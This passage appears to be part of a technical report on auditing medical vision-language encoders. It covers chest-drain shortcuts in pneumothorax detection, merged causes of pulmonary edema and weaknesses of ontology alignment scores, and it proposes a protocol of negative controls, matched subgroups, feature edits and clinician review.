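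By those counts, 63 percent of the test images with a pneumothorax are labelled as showing a drain, as are 46 percent of those without. A feature that followed these labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.59, so labelled drains alone can't account for MedCLIP's 0.839. But the labels are doubtful. A classifier generated them, and 46 percent seems too high for images without a pneumothorax. The classifier also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images labelled as having no drain and found drains in three of them.

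They do see signs of a shortcut in the deeper layers. For X-rays without a pneumothorax, the probes were more confident when there was a drain. However, they define confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. A prediction of 0.1 is as confident as one of 0.9, so the curves don't show whether the drain pushed the prediction towards pneumothorax.

BiomedCLIP seems to detect support devices more easily than pneumothorax. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), its vision model had an AUROC of 0.727 for support devices, the highest of 13 labels, and 0.576 for pneumothorax. The device label covers many kinds of equipment besides drains. Still, equipment is probably an easier signal to learn than the disease for a pneumothorax classifier trained on this encoder.

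### Two causes of pulmonary edema

The drain example concerns the model mechanism, the part of the image that drives a feature. Pulmonary edema shows the same problem with disease mechanisms. In heart failure, pressure builds up behind the left side of the heart and forces fluid into the lungs. In acute lung injury, which can follow a severe infection, the walls of the small blood vessels are damaged and leak. The two conditions are treated differently but may share the radiology label "edema".

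On an X-ray, an enlarged heart and fluid around both lungs suggest heart failure, while a normal-sized heart and patchy shadows towards the edges of the lungs suggest lung injury. The signs overlap, and some patients have both conditions.

Suppose 200 patients have edema, 140 from heart failure and 60 from lung injury. The heart looks enlarged in 98 of the first group and 15 of the second. If a patient's heart looks enlarged, the probability that heart failure caused the edema is 87 percent (98 of 113). If it doesn't, the probability is 48 percent (42 of 87). Other signs on the X-ray would help with some of these 87 patients. For the rest, doctors need the medical history, blood tests or an ultrasound scan of the heart.

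This limit applies to every encoder that receives only the image. If $M$ is the cause, $X$ the image and $\mathbf{v} = f(X)$ its vector, then

$$I(M; \mathbf{v}) \le I(M; X)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The vector can't contain more information about the cause than the image does. An encoder is therefore not at fault for merging two patients whose X-rays give no clue to the cause. If it discards the size of the heart, on the other hand, it loses evidence that the image did contain. An auditor should look for that evidence in the whole vector, because the edema feature may ignore the heart while a separate feature records its size.

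Many alignment scores can't detect either kind of merging, because they represent each concept by its average vector. Let $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ be the average for edema. In one encoder, the average vectors for heart failure and for lung injury are both equal to $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$. In another, they are

$$\mathbf{m}_{\text{heart}} = \bar{\mathbf{v}} + 0.3\,\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \mathbf{m}_{\text{injury}} = \bar{\mathbf{v}} - 0.7\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

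With 70 percent of patients in the first group and 30 percent in the second, the overall average is again $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$, no matter how large the separation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is. Any score that uses only this average is the same for both encoders.

A finer ontology can reveal that an encoder mixes distinct mechanisms. ICD-10 puts edema from heart failure under I50.1, in the circulatory chapter, and the respiratory distress syndrome caused by severe lung injury under J80, in the respiratory chapter. An encoder that confused the two could score lower against ICD-10 but not against CheXpert, which has a single label for edema. Even ICD-10 can't reveal distinctions it doesn't contain, such as whether an encoder relied on the lung or on a tube.

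### Findings and devices in one description

MedCLIP's sparse features show signs of both problems. Renzulli and colleagues list 21 descriptions that passed their naming test, and nine of them mention edema. Of those nine, three add an enlarged heart, which suggests heart failure, two leave open whether the cause is edema or infection, and none mentions lung injury.

Four of the 21 descriptions combine a finding with medical equipment:

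| Feature | Finding in the description | Equipment in the description | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Interstitial lung disease on both sides | Several central venous lines | 73% |
| 283 | Severe right-sided pneumothorax, air under the skin | Several lines or tubes | 73% |
| 1251 | Pulmonary edema | Cardiac device | 72% |
| 1266 | Infiltrates in both lungs | Central line | 70% |

Feature 283 is the only one of the 21 whose description mentions a pneumothorax, so the list contains no pneumothorax feature without tubes.

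These descriptions are a warning sign, but they don't prove that the features rely on equipment. Very ill patients often have several lines and tubes, so a feature that responds only to the lungs would also have equipment in its top images. MedGemma, the model that wrote the descriptions, may have listed everything visible in those images. Alternatively, the feature may respond only to the equipment, or only when equipment and disease occur together.

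The detection accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 22 of the 30 activating images for feature 283 show tubes, and 8 of the 30 non-activating images do too. A judge who looked only for tubes, and never at the lungs, would classify 44 of the 60 images correctly, an accuracy of 73 percent.

CheXpert's labels don't help much either, because they don't record chest drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate drain classifier for CheXpert, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the X-rays that it scored very high or very low. The top images of feature 283 could be sorted the same way, but having a person check a few hundred of them for drains would be more reliable.

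### Vectors built from the hierarchy

If a developer uses the ontology to build the representation, a high alignment score is even weaker evidence. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make this easy to see because their method needs no training. It represents medical codes, not images. Each diagnosis has a path through five levels, from a major disease category down to the full ICD code. BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, turns the description at each level into a vector, and SMI adds up the five:

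$$\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{SMI}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \mathbf{e}_{a_i^{(\ell)}}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the ancestor of code $i$ at level $\ell$, and the code itself is at level five.

Type 2 diabetes has separate codes for kidney complications (E11.2) and eye complications (E11.3). If these codes shared the first four levels, and all the vectors in the sums had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity would be 4/5, or 0.8. Two codes that shared only the major category would have a similarity of 0.2, and codes from different categories would have 0. Real BioBERT vectors are not at right angles, but the formula still pulls codes from the same category together.

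Song and colleagues then grouped the vectors into as many clusters as there were major categories. Normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 when the clusters match the categories exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.77 for SMI and 0.39 for plain BioBERT. The silhouette scores were 0.52 and 0.04, respectively. But the category used for scoring is also the first term of every SMI sum, so the result shows only that the ontology is still recognisable after the addition and is not evidence that the language model discovered it.

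Nor does SMI do anything to separate E11.2 from E11.3. When one vector is subtracted from the other, the four shared terms cancel:

$$\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{SMI}} - \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{SMI}} = \mathbf{e}_i^{(5)} - \mathbf{e}_j^{(5)}$$

The plain BioBERT vectors differ by the same amount. SMI moves both codes away from other diseases but leaves the distance between them unchanged.

Song and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method improves the signal-to-noise ratio for any pair of codes. In the proof, the distance between the codes' true meanings stays fixed while the noise shrinks. For siblings like these, averaging over the levels also shrinks the distance, and the noise in the shared terms cancels anyway. The ratio therefore doesn't improve for the pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

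### What closeness to related codes is good for

Grouping related codes can still be useful. Like SMI, *HCOE* adds up the vectors along each code's path, using a hyperbolic form of addition, but it trains the vectors first. Training pulls the hyperbolic vectors of parents and children together and pushes other codes away. The researchers tested the result on PheCode, a different grouping of ICD codes that they hadn't used in training. HCOE had an F1 of 80.6 percent, compared with 76.5 for the next best method and 69.9 for BioBERT. The training therefore captured more than the structure of one particular tree. But PheCode also groups codes by disease, so the test still favors placing related codes together.

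The researchers also used the vectors to predict what happened to hospital patients in MIMIC-IV. HCOE matched or beat every other method on all eight measures, but some margins were small. For death within 90 days, its AUROC was 87.2 percent and the best competitor's was 86.2, with standard errors of about one point. The improvement was clearer for 98 rarely prescribed drugs. HCOE's top 15 suggestions included the correct drug in 44.2 percent of cases, compared with 42.7 for the best competitor, with standard errors of 0.3.

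SMI also reached 44.2 percent on this test when its levels had different weights. The two studies share several researchers and describe the same 98 drugs, but BioBERT scored 37.6 percent in one and 40.6 percent in the other. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on how the researchers ran the competing methods.

A benefit for rare drugs makes sense because a model sees few prescriptions for them and can use what it learned about related drugs. This is a good reason to place related concepts close together, but it isn't evidence that the vectors separate mechanisms. A model can suggest a plausible drug without distinguishing between two related diseases the patient might have.

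Matching drugs to diagnoses requires more than closeness within one hierarchy, and HCOE did poorly at it. Half of the test pairs were real matches, and 54.2 percent of the pairs that HCOE accepted were correct. Its F1 of 56.7 percent was the highest of all the methods, but accepting every pair would have given an F1 of 66.7 percent.

### Near-perfect scores on ontology statements

*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) shows that an ontology score can rise a lot with little benefit elsewhere. The study used 163 ontologies from biology, engineering and other fields to create 171,007 sets of three sentences: a true statement, a paraphrase of it and a false statement in similar words. A medical set might be "pneumothorax is a kind of pleural disease", "pleural diseases include pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax is a kind of pleural effusion".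 A model succeeds if the true statement's vector is closer to the paraphrase's than to the false statement's.

The text encoder MPNet succeeded on 63.6 percent of the sets. Fine-tuning on such sentences with a hyperbolic loss raised this to 98.9 percent, although the test sentences came from ontologies not used in training. A Euclidean version of the loss gave 98.5 percent.

Babaei Giglou and colleagues then tested the models on finding the parents of concepts in five ontologies. The table shows the percentage of MPNet's first suggestions that were right.

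| Ontology | Before fine-tuning | Euclidean loss | Hyperbolic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 5.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Schema.org | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| SWEET (environmental science) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Biomedical investigations | 7.6 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Plant Ontology | 10.5 | 8.0 | 12.6 |

The Euclidean loss worsened results on all five ontologies, and did the same for a second encoder. The hyperbolic loss improved results on four and worsened them on one. A third training method, based on preferences, improved results on the sentence test but was much worse on every ontology. With the hyperbolic loss, matching equivalent concepts across ontologies improved by a few points at most.

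Babaei Giglou and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the models learned to recognise how the false sentences had been made. One language model had written all the training and test sentences. The study doesn't involve images or disease mechanisms, but it shows that training on ontology statements can produce a nearly perfect score without a matching improvement in finding a concept's parent.

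### ConceptCLIP uses medical concepts and diagnoses well

ConceptCLIP is the best evidence that ontology guidance can improve more than ontology scores. Nie and colleagues trained it on image-caption pairs tagged with UMLS concepts and tested it on diagnosis instead of agreement with UMLS. Without task-specific training, its average AUROC across ten types of medical image was 6.81 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier medical encoder. In a comparison with and without the concept training, that training accounted for an improvement of 3.76 percent.

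Later tests covered nine private datasets from several hospitals. According to Nie and colleagues, ConceptCLIP had the highest AUROC on all nine, and the lead was statistically significant on eight. Eight clinicians judged 92 cases before and after they saw heat maps of the concepts. Their accuracy in identifying findings rose from 68.1 to 76.2 percent. Part of this rise may come from looking at the same image twice, since the clinicians never took a second look without a heat map.

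Given these diagnostic gains, the concepts evidently helped the encoder learn something useful. But the training method could also attach a standard medical name to a shortcut. For each concept in a caption, the software finds the image region that currently matches it best and strengthens that match. Suppose a caption mentions a pneumothorax, and the concept has a similarity of 0.22 with the edge of the collapsed lung and 0.31 with the chest drain. Training would then strengthen the link between "pneumothorax" and the drain. The UMLS tag makes the name consistent across millions of captions, but it doesn't show which region the name refers to.

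Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this step may sometimes select artefacts or other misleading local patterns, but they don't report how often. A high AUROC on images from new hospitals makes some shortcuts less likely, such as a marker used by only one hospital. It does little to rule out drains as a shortcut, because doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax.

### How well supported is the argument?

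The premise about scores has the best support, because anyone can check it in the formulas. A silhouette score can be 1 even when distinct mechanisms within each group are completely merged, and an average vector for edema hides any difference between its causes. It is well known in medicine that one finding can have several causes.

The premise about image evidence depends more on experiments, which provide good evidence that some pneumothorax classifiers respond to drains. The evidence for vision-language encoders is suggestive. Five of six did better on images with drains, but differences in how visible the pneumothorax was could explain part of the gap.

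No study appears to have shown an ontology-guided vision-language encoder that scores high on alignment and also has a concept that demonstrably mixes mechanisms. MedCLIP comes closest, because its training targets came from UMLS terms and researchers have tested it for drain shortcuts. But Pedersen and colleagues didn't measure its alignment with an ontology, and it had the lowest Hierarchical Overlap Score of the five encoders in Schaper and colleagues' audit. MedCLIP may therefore use a shortcut despite being trained with medical concepts, but it isn't evidence that a well-aligned encoder does. HARP's features and the CLIP model that Schaper and colleagues fine-tuned on their taxonomy would be better candidates, but there are no published results for either on pneumothorax with and without a drain.

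## Which tests should an audit include to tell mechanisms apart?

To tell mechanisms apart, an audit needs at least one test that a detector labelled "pneumothorax" would fail if it actually responded to chest drains. Researchers have published most of the necessary tests separately, but no audit of a clinical vision-language encoder appears to have combined them. The protocol below puts them in order. That order and the steps marked as proposals are this report's own, based on the weaknesses of the published scores.

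| Step | What it helps to rule out | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the concepts, ontology edition and pass marks | A standard chosen to suit the result | Fixed concepts and thresholds; pass marks for alignment are a proposal |
| 2. Split by patient and hold out a hospital | Memorised patients and local cues | Several studies |
| 3. Report alignment with accuracy and separation | Good alignment from merged concepts | Alignment with accuracy; adding separation is a proposal |
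| 4. Run negative controls | Scores that chance or an untrained network could reach | Random encoder, on CT and MRI; the other two are proposals |
| 5. Score matched subgroups | A cue that the auditor suspects | Chest drains; matching by size is a proposal |
| 6. Compare independent measurements | Cues that nobody suspected | Cancer data |
| 7. Edit features and images | Features without any effect, and wrong names | Feature edits; paired image edits are a proposal |
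| 8. Have clinicians review failures | Wrong names and wrong labels | Ratings of outputs; blind review of failures is a proposal |

### Before the first score

An auditor can usually choose between several ontologies, editions, thresholds and autoencoder settings. If a worthless encoder had a 5 percent chance of passing under each of ten independent choices, an auditor who tried all ten would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing it pass at least once. The auditor should therefore write down the concepts, the edition and the pass marks, such as an AUROC of at least 0.80 for pneumothorax without a drain, before computing anything.

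*SCALE* (2026), a study of microscope images of cancer, shows how to keep the definitions of concepts fixed. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and described each feature by the ten image tiles that activated it most. They took these tiles only from the autoencoder's training data and used the same tiles in later experiments, so the test results could not influence what a concept meant.

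The split between training and test sets matters because images of the same patient resemble each other. Suppose a patient has five X-rays, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of going into the training set and otherwise goes into the test set. For any X-ray in the test set, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set. The problem is worse with scans, which contain many slices that look almost the same as their neighbours. Wesp and colleagues, who had about 490 slices per scan, split the data by scan and withheld all data from three of their ten institutions.

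Testing on images from a held-out hospital exposes reliance on cues such as a local film marker. Those images must be excluded from training the encoder, as well as the autoencoder and the probes. Even then, the test can't expose reliance on a cue as widespread as a chest drain.

### Alignment, accuracy and separation

Schwalbe and colleagues found that more accurate encoders tended to match human ontologies less well, so an audit should report accuracy alongside alignment. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) shows that a hierarchical score can be misleading by itself. The paper trained image classifiers on 1,010 species and measured the severity of each mistake by how far up the biological taxonomy the true and predicted species first share an ancestor.

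With ordinary training, 44.0 percent of predictions were wrong and the average mistake had a severity of 2.43. The researchers also trained classifiers with soft labels, which give related species part of the target probability. Strong soft labels reduced the average severity of a mistake to 2.10, probably in part because the classifier made many additional mild mistakes. The error rate rose to 55.5 percent. Averaged over all images, with correct predictions counted as zero, severity rose from 1.07 to 1.16. Weak soft labels slightly reduced this average, to 1.03, with the same error rate as ordinary training.

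The protocol also measures how well an encoder separates related cases, which accuracy for each finding doesn't show. For every pair of sibling concepts, such as fracture and osteopenia, the auditor trains a linear probe to distinguish them and reports its AUROC on new patients. The auditor can use the same method to compare cases of one finding that have different known causes. An encoder that gave all skeletal findings the same vector would score 0.50 on fracture versus osteopenia, however well it matched the taxonomy's main branches.

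### Permuted hierarchies

A permuted hierarchy keeps the shape of the real tree but puts the concepts on its leaves at random. The auditor scores the same encoder against many such trees, for example 999. The real tree would score better than all 999 by chance in about one audit in 1,000.

Abstraction match, the score by which Boggust and colleagues measure how much uncertainty disappears one level up, cannot be interpreted without this control. If $P_g$ is the total probability of parent $g$, entropy obeys

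$$H(\text{children}) = H(\text{parents}) + \sum_g P_g\, H(\text{children within } g)$$

The last term is the abstraction match for an image. Probabilities and entropies are never negative, so merging classes never raises the entropy, and even a tree that groups classes nonsensically gets a match of zero or more.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to effusion, 30 percent to pleural thickening, and 10 percent each to fracture and osteopenia. The entropy is 1.69 bits. The correct tree merges these into 80 percent pleural and 20 percent skeletal, which reduces the entropy to 0.72 bits and gives a match of 0.96 bits. A wrong tree that pairs effusion with fracture, and thickening with osteopenia, still gets a match of 0.71 bits. Only the difference of 0.25 bits is evidence that the model's uncertainty follows medical groupings.

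Shuffling all the findings across the tree is a weak control because it scatters fractures among the lung diseases, so an encoder that only separates bones from lungs will score better on the real tree. Shuffling the findings within each main branch is a stricter control, because the encoder then has to group related lung findings together to score better on the real tree.

If developers trained the encoder on an ontology, the auditor also needs a version trained on a permuted one. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) shows why in another field. It compared networks whose connections follow known biological pathways with equally sparse versions that used random associations instead. Over 20 runs per model, the random versions did as well as the originals or better, so the biology in the connections did not explain the networks' performance. For three of the models, including PathDNN, the random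 versions did significantly better.

The taxonomy mattered more in *Making Better Mistakes*. Classifiers trained on a randomised species tree made much more severe mistakes, as measured on that tree. They could not easily learn groups that had no basis in appearance. Yet at several settings they made fewer mistakes overall than classifiers trained on the real tree, so higher accuracy would not have shown that the real taxonomy was useful.

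*AnimalCLAP* (2026) reports a related test with animal sounds. The encoder learned from texts that list each animal's class, order, family, genus and species, and accuracy fell significantly when the researchers randomised the order of these ranks. However, each text still gave the animal's correct family and genus, so this tests the effect of word order more than the effect of correct taxonomy.

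Nobody appears to have published either kind of permuted-hierarchy control for a medical vision-language encoder. HARP, the method that reduced concept fragmentation, would be a good one to test first. If training on a shuffled UMLS also reduced the effective number of features per concept to about 22, little of HARP's improvement would come from medical knowledge.

### Shuffled concept labels

In this test, the auditor keeps the tree unchanged, randomly reassigns the concept labels among the images, and repeats the whole analysis. A probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC near 0.50 on new patients. A higher value would point to an error such as test images in the training data.

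The shuffled-label control also corrects for searching through thousands of features. Suppose an autoencoder has 5,000 active features and the auditor looks for the one that correlates best with "effusion" in 100 images. Even if all 5,000 were unrelated to effusion, the best correlation would be about 0.37, assuming the features varied independently and roughly normally. Real features don't vary this way, so repeating the search with shuffled labels gives a more reliable threshold than a formula.

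The closest published example in medical imaging uses brain scans to predict an outcome, not clinical concepts. In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026), a network predicted people's mental rotation ability from MRI scans. When trained on shuffled scores, the network still fitted its training data increasingly well, but its predictions for new people moved towards chance. The researchers conclude that the original result reflects brain anatomy, not spurious correlations.

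Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything else, including any confounder, so passing this control does not rule out a confounder. If older people had lower scores and the network had learned to recognise age, it would still pass. A network that detects chest drains instead of pneumothorax would also pass, because shuffled pneumothorax labels no longer coincide with drains.

The control is much more useful if the auditor shuffles the pneumothorax labels separately among the images with drains and among those without. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, 80 of the 100 images with drains and 20 of the other 900 still have the label after the shuffle, so the drain detector's correlation with the label stays at 0.78.

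Suppose instead that a feature responds to the lung's edge. It finds 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in images with and without drains, and gives two false alarms in the first group and 18 in the second. Its correlation also starts at 0.78 but falls to about 0.48. The remaining correlation arises because pneumothorax is more common in patients with drains. This version is a proposal, and it requires reliable labels for the suspected cue.

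### Untrained encoders

The third negative control is to train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of an encoder with random weights. If this autoencoder scores as high as the one trained on the real encoder's vectors, that score can't be evidence of what the real encoder learned.

Wesp and colleagues' untrained encoder allowed good reconstruction but poor recognition of anatomy. The result on their monosemanticity score is less clear. A feature's score is the similarity between the sets of organs in its ten top images, multiplied by how concentrated the organ counts are on a few organs. Each autoencoder setting's score is the average over its ten best features.

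| Encoder | Monosemanticity across 32 settings |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.356–0.714 |
| BiomedParse | 0.036–0.394 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038–0.202 |

DINOv3 scores clearly higher than the random encoder. But BiomedParse's range overlaps with its untrained copy's, so a BiomedParse score of 0.15 wouldn't show that training had made the features more specific. An auditor should compare the trained and random encoders at the same setting.

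Experiments on language models give stronger reasons for caution. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of different sizes and on copies with random weights. A second language model described 100 features per autoencoder, then used each description to judge which marked words activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. When they instead replaced every input word with fresh random numbers, the scores fell to near chance.

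A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. The word "heart" always enters it as the same vector, so a feature can respond to "heart" even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few words. An untrained X-ray encoder might similarly pass on information about overall brightness or a large metal object. A model used to name the encoder's features could then produce plausible descriptions such as "inverted radiograph" or "pacemaker".

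Measures differ in how well they distinguish a trained model from a random one. *SAEBench* (2025) compared a trained Pythia model with a random one and found that the trained model did much better on most tests that use labels, including probes that use only a few features. The random model did better on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's features affects that concept more than others. The researchers warn that they designed these tests to compare autoencoders for the same model, and that probes on a random model start from lower accuracy. An auditor should check which measures distinguish the trained encoder from a random one before relying on any of them.

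*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the model beneath it. When parts of the autoencoder were frozen at random values, probes using five features performed only 3 to 8 percent worse than with full training. When the random directions could be adjusted slightly, the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors about as well as a fully trained one. This is a separate control, because a well-trained encoder may contain so much information that even random features support a good probe.

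### Matched subgroups

In a matched-subgroup test, the auditor splits cases of one finding by whether the suspected cue is present and scores each group separately. For pneumothorax, the auditor makes the comparison first among patients with drains and then among those without. The drain detector scores only 0.50 in each group.

Differences in pneumothorax size could explain part of the gap that Sourget and colleagues found. To rule this out, radiologists can grade the size of each pneumothorax, and the auditor can pair every case without a drain with a case of similar size that has one. Matching can only remove recorded differences, and patients also differ in other ways, such as how ill they are and whether they were lying down.

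The subgroups are often too small to give a clear answer. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, an encoder might have an AUROC of 0.90 among patients with drains (80 positive, 20 negative) and 0.80 among patients without (20 positive, 880 negative). A standard approximation gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.84 to 0.96 and 0.68 to 0.92. The interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the test can neither confirm nor exclude a large gap.

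Adding healthy patients would barely reduce the uncertainty, which comes mostly from the 20 pneumothoraces without drains. With 80 such cases, the interval for the difference would narrow to roughly 0.01 to 0.19. This calculation treats the images as independent. If some patients have several X-rays, the auditor should compute the interval by resampling whole patients.

The same design works for disease mechanisms. An auditor could take patients with edema from heart failure and patients with edema from lung injury, match them by amount of fluid, and test whether the image vectors distinguish the two groups. The auditor has to determine the cause of each patient's edema from evidence other than the X-ray.

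### Independent measurements

Matched subgroups work only for a cue that somebody has thought of. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DECAT for use when nobody knows what the confounder might be. DECAT compares different kinds of data from the same patients, such as microscope images of a tumour and measurements of its gene activity.

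DECAT sorts the signal behind a prediction into four categories: shared, modality-specific, spurious or no signal. A shared signal appears in both modalities and is stable across patient groups. A modality-specific signal is also stable but appears in only one modality. A spurious signal predicts the label but shifts when the mix of patients changes. If the evidence is too weak to decide, DECAT returns "indeterminate". It uses five measures and compares each with the results from random permutations of the data.

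Steiner and colleagues first tested DECAT on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and found that it can mislead audits of encoders like CLIP. DECAT identified a shared signal in 95 to 98 percent of cases for CLIP and for another method that also gives each kind of data a single vector. But it never identified a modality-specific signal in either, because their vectors don't keep shared and specific information apart. For CLIP, DECAT also labelled a confounded signal "shared" in about 20 percent of cases. This error became more common with larger samples, since more data made the signal easier to detect without making its origin any clearer. DECAT almost never made this error for models that store shared and specific information separately.

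The team also applied DECAT to 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. It detected confounding by cancer type that AUROC did not reveal, without using labels for the confounder. On these real data, CLIP-type models led to false claims of shared signal in most cases where there was none.

DECAT depends on assumptions that clinical vision-language encoders often violate. The two kinds of data must be independent biological measurements, and Steiner and colleagues explicitly exclude clinical notes and billing codes. An X-ray and a heart ultrasound would qualify, but an X-ray and its report don't, because a radiologist wrote the report from the X-ray. The mix of patients must also differ enough between groups for a confounder to cause a shift. If 80 percent of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain in every group, a drain detector could look stable.

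Even agreement between independent measurements doesn't prove a shared mechanism, as Steiner and colleagues acknowledge. A chest drain is visible on both X-rays and CT scans, so a drain signal could appear in both, remain stable across hospitals and count as shared, although it isn't part of the disease. When only X-rays are available, an auditor can still use the part of DECAT that tests for signal and stability, which the team applied to five encoders of microscope images.

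### Changing a feature

The tests so far compare existing images and labels. In an intervention, the auditor changes a feature and checks whether the output changes. This can show that the model uses the feature, which a correlation cannot do.

An early example in radiology is SAE-Rad, a 2024 system that writes chest X-ray reports from sparse features. Its developers trained an autoencoder on the vectors of an X-ray encoder, with about 14 features active per image. They also trained an image generator to redraw an X-ray from its vector. They could then raise or lower one feature, rebuild the vector and generate a new image. Their published examples add and remove a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, and the difference between the two generated images shows where the change occurred.

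Radiologists can easily check these pictures, but the pictures also depend on the generator, which learned from real X-rays where pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together. If raising the pacemaker feature also produces a larger heart, the encoder may have mixed the two concepts, or the generator may have enlarged the heart because the two often occur together in its training data. Two features are too few to show how often such edits work.

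*SCALE* has a similar difficulty for a different reason. It edits a concept using the average of all feature activations in the concept's ten top tiles, not just the feature that defines it, so the edit includes whatever else those tiles have in common. If an auditor did this for pneumothorax and nine of the ten images showed a drain, the edit would also add drains.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, edited three models that write chest X-ray reports: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. At each of four layers, they selected the roughly 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then tested these features one at a time on 100 validation images to see how the number of errors changed. They counted errors with GREEN, which uses a language model to compare each generated report with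 the radiologist's.

For the final test, they switched off features that seemed to cause errors and doubled features that seemed to prevent them. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's internal vector, $\mathbf{z}$ its feature activations and $\mathbf{z}'$ the edited activations, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\left[\text{decode}(\mathbf{z}') - \text{decode}(\mathbf{z})\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Adding only the difference keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the report.

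On 3,314 test images from MIMIC-CXR, a combined quality score rose by 5.4 percent for RadVLM, 7.2 percent for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0 percent for CheXOne, relative to each model's starting score. For RadVLM, however, the number of clinically significant errors also rose:

| Error in RadVLM's reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
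| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The edited model missed 654 fewer findings but reported 1,112 more that weren't in the radiologist's report. Its GREEN quality score still improved because the metric adds more for a recovered finding than it subtracts for a new false one. With the same features and settings, the results were better on IU-Xray, another collection, where missed findings fell by 850 and total errors by 713. The features therefore have an effect beyond the images the team used to select them.

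These edits change the part of the model that writes the text, not the image encoder. They show that sparse features can control a medical report, but not whether the encoder separates the findings.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) tests edits that follow a hierarchy of concepts. Its model, HypCBM, classifies everyday images using only the scores of named concepts. Each concept has a cone in hyperbolic space, and the cones of general concepts contain the more specific ones. A user who switches off "animal" also switches off "dog" and every other concept in the "animal" cone.

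For images that the model had misclassified, the team switched off an influential concept that wasn't present in the image. This corrected the prediction for 19 percent more images than in a comparable model without the hierarchy. Switching off random concepts had almost no effect on the model's confidence, so it is unlikely that just any edit would have worked. Other intervention studies should include the same control, switching off as many random features as they do targeted ones.

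In HypCBM, "dog" disappears together with "animal" because the software removes both, so this isn't evidence that one causes the other. The hierarchy was also far from consistent before any edit. At the strictest setting on a scene dataset, an active concept's parent was active only 17 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent in the model without the hierarchy. A cone that followed a medical taxonomy also wouldn't separate a pneumothorax from its drain, because switching off "devices" would remove the drain concept but leave a drain detector filed under pleural disease.

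### An effect does not confirm a name

Suppose feature $k$ has strength $a_k$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$. Switching it off changes an image's similarity to the prompt $\mathbf{u}$, up to scaling, by

$$\Delta = -a_k\,(\mathbf{d}_k^\top \mathbf{u})$$

The formula doesn't include what made the feature active. If a drain detector and a lung-edge detector have the same strength and direction, switching off either one lowers the pneumothorax score by the same amount. This drop shows that the feature affects the score, but the feature's name could still be wrong.

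Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' results include likely examples. At one layer of RadVLM, switching off any one of 80 features led to fewer false findings but more missing ones. A feature for a particular disease might do this, but so would one that makes the model mention more findings. Feature 15810 had the strongest protective effect against false findings at that layer, yet the team found that it responds to repeated phrases, mostly late in the report. It was active in only 43 of 9,951 studies. A sample of 100 would contain fewer than one such study on average, so the feature's measured effect may also rest on very few reports.

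To test a name, the auditor has to change the image and watch the feature. With a pneumothorax and a drain in the same X-ray, software can erase one and leave the other:

| Edit to the image | Lung-edge feature | Drain feature |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the drain | Stays active | Switches off |
| Erase the lung's edge | Switches off | Stays active |

Erasing a structure from an image can leave traces that the encoder responds to, so the auditor should also erase an area of the same size elsewhere as a control. A radiologist should confirm that the edited images look realistic and that only the intended structure is missing. Describing the mechanism takes both the image edit, which shows what drives the feature, and the feature edit, which shows what the feature changes.

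### Reviewing the failures

Clinicians should see the cases that went wrong: findings the encoder missed, false alarms, matched pairs with very different scores, and image edits with unexpected effects. Unlike the residents who rated RadPRISM's outputs, they should first describe each image without knowing the feature's name or the encoder's score. The sample should include some successes so that clinicians can check whether a device visible in every failure is just as common among the successes.

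Some of these failures will be labelling errors, such as a drain that the labelling software missed. Others may reveal an unsuspected cue, such as the patient's position if most false alarms come from patients lying down. The auditor can then use matched subgroups again to test the new cue, on images that played no part in finding it. Even if none of 60 randomly chosen failures shows a particular cue, it could still be present in up to about 5 percent of all failures.
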